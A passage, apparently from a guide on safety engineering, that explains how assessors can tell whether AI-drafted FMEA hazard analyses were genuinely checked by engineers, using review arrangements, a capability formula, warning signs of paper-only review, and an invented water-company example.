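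An assessor from a regulator or certification body usually sees only the finished analysis. *The Competence Shadow* points out that an FMEA table written mostly by an AI can look identical to one that engineers thought through. Siddique gives assessors three questions to help tell them apart.

**Which arrangement did the team use?** It may have used any of the four arrangements described earlier, and the arrangement can differ between parts of one project. The assessor can't answer this from a written procedure alone and needs to know when the engineer saved her first record, when she first opened the AI's draft, and how many hours she spent.

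**Was the AI good enough for that arrangement?** This matters most for AI-first review, which Siddique says a team should have to justify if it lacks evidence about the AI's capability. The best evidence would be a test of the same model version on older plants with well-known hazards. A supplier's general benchmark score would not show whether the AI was good enough.

The team can use its own measurements in Siddique's formula. If its engineers find 70% of known hazards when working blind, and AI-first reviewers find half as many of the AI's omissions as blind analysts do, the AI must find at least:

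0.7 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 54%

Below that level, AI-first review finds fewer hazards than an engineer working alone. Even above it, the review could have problems with hard hazards that the average doesn't show.

The team should be able to show who or what first identified each hazard, who checked it, and which drawing or log they used. This requires the original lists as well as the reconciliation table. Siddique argues that if most claims came from the AI and people only edited the text, the AI's ability limits the quality of the analysis, however skilled the people were.

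The same records can reveal a check that exists only on paper:

- The engineer opened the AI's draft before she saved her own list, or her list uses its order and wording.
- Sealed records contain only a few obvious hazards, and nobody has sent one back.
- The reconciliation table drops most hazards that only a person found, with reasons such as "not credible".
- Reviewers at different sites use the same sentences to explain their decisions.
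- The company reports perfect scores on seeded errors but has not changed the errors for years.
- The schedule allows no time to correct anything the second reviewer might find.

None of these proves that a review was worthless. Two engineers may use similar wording because they follow the same manual. To find out more, the assessor can choose a node, study its drawings for a few hours before reading the analysis, and then ask the reviewer about any differences. A reviewer who traced the trip signal herself should be able to show its path on the wiring drawing. Stein likewise wants audits to examine the whole process of human and AI review as well as the AI's output.

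### A review that has stopped working

Suppose a water company has used blind first assessments and seeded errors for two years. All the figures in this example are invented, and the AI's error rate is 8% of rows in both years:

| Measure | Last year | This year | Change it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded wrong entries found | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 | None yet |
| Seeded deletions found | 28 of 40 | 14 of 40 | Give reviewers time to search from the drawings |
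| Hazards added to the AI's drafts of four nodes | 12 blind, 5 AI-first | 4 blind, 4 AI-first | Send back thin first records |
| Engineer's list, AI's list and overlap for one node | 20, 15 and 10 | 22, 24 and 21 | Lock the draft until the engineer has saved her list |
| AI rows changed by reviewers | 60 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | Give each reviewer fewer rows |
| Typical hours for a blind assessment | 12 | 5 | Restore the hours |

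The company still passes an audit that checks only whether each node has a first record and a signature. Its overall detection rate for seeded errors has fallen from 80% to 60%, too large a drop to blame on chance with 80 errors a year. Nearly all of the drop comes from deletions. Reviewers still check the rows in front of them, but they have mostly stopped looking for missing ones.

The blind analysts used to add more than twice as many hazards as the AI-first reviewers, and now they add the same number. The AI may have improved and left fewer hazards to find, but this is unlikely to fully explain the change, because the reviewers missed hazards that the organiser had deliberately deleted. The shorter hours suggest that the first assessments have become a formality.

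The overlap gives the most misleading result because the two lists weren't independent. The access log shows that the engineer opened the AI's draft the day before she saved her own list. The formula estimates 22 × 24 ÷ 21, or about 25 hazards, and the two lists together contain exactly 25, which makes it look as though none were missed.

The company should restore the hours first, because the other changes will achieve little without them. Within weeks, it will be able to tell from time records and access logs whether people are following the procedure again. Finding out whether detection has recovered will take another year of seeded errors. Meanwhile, the company has a year of analyses that may have missed hazards. Engineers who have not read them should reassess the high-consequence nodes blind, starting with equipment already in use.
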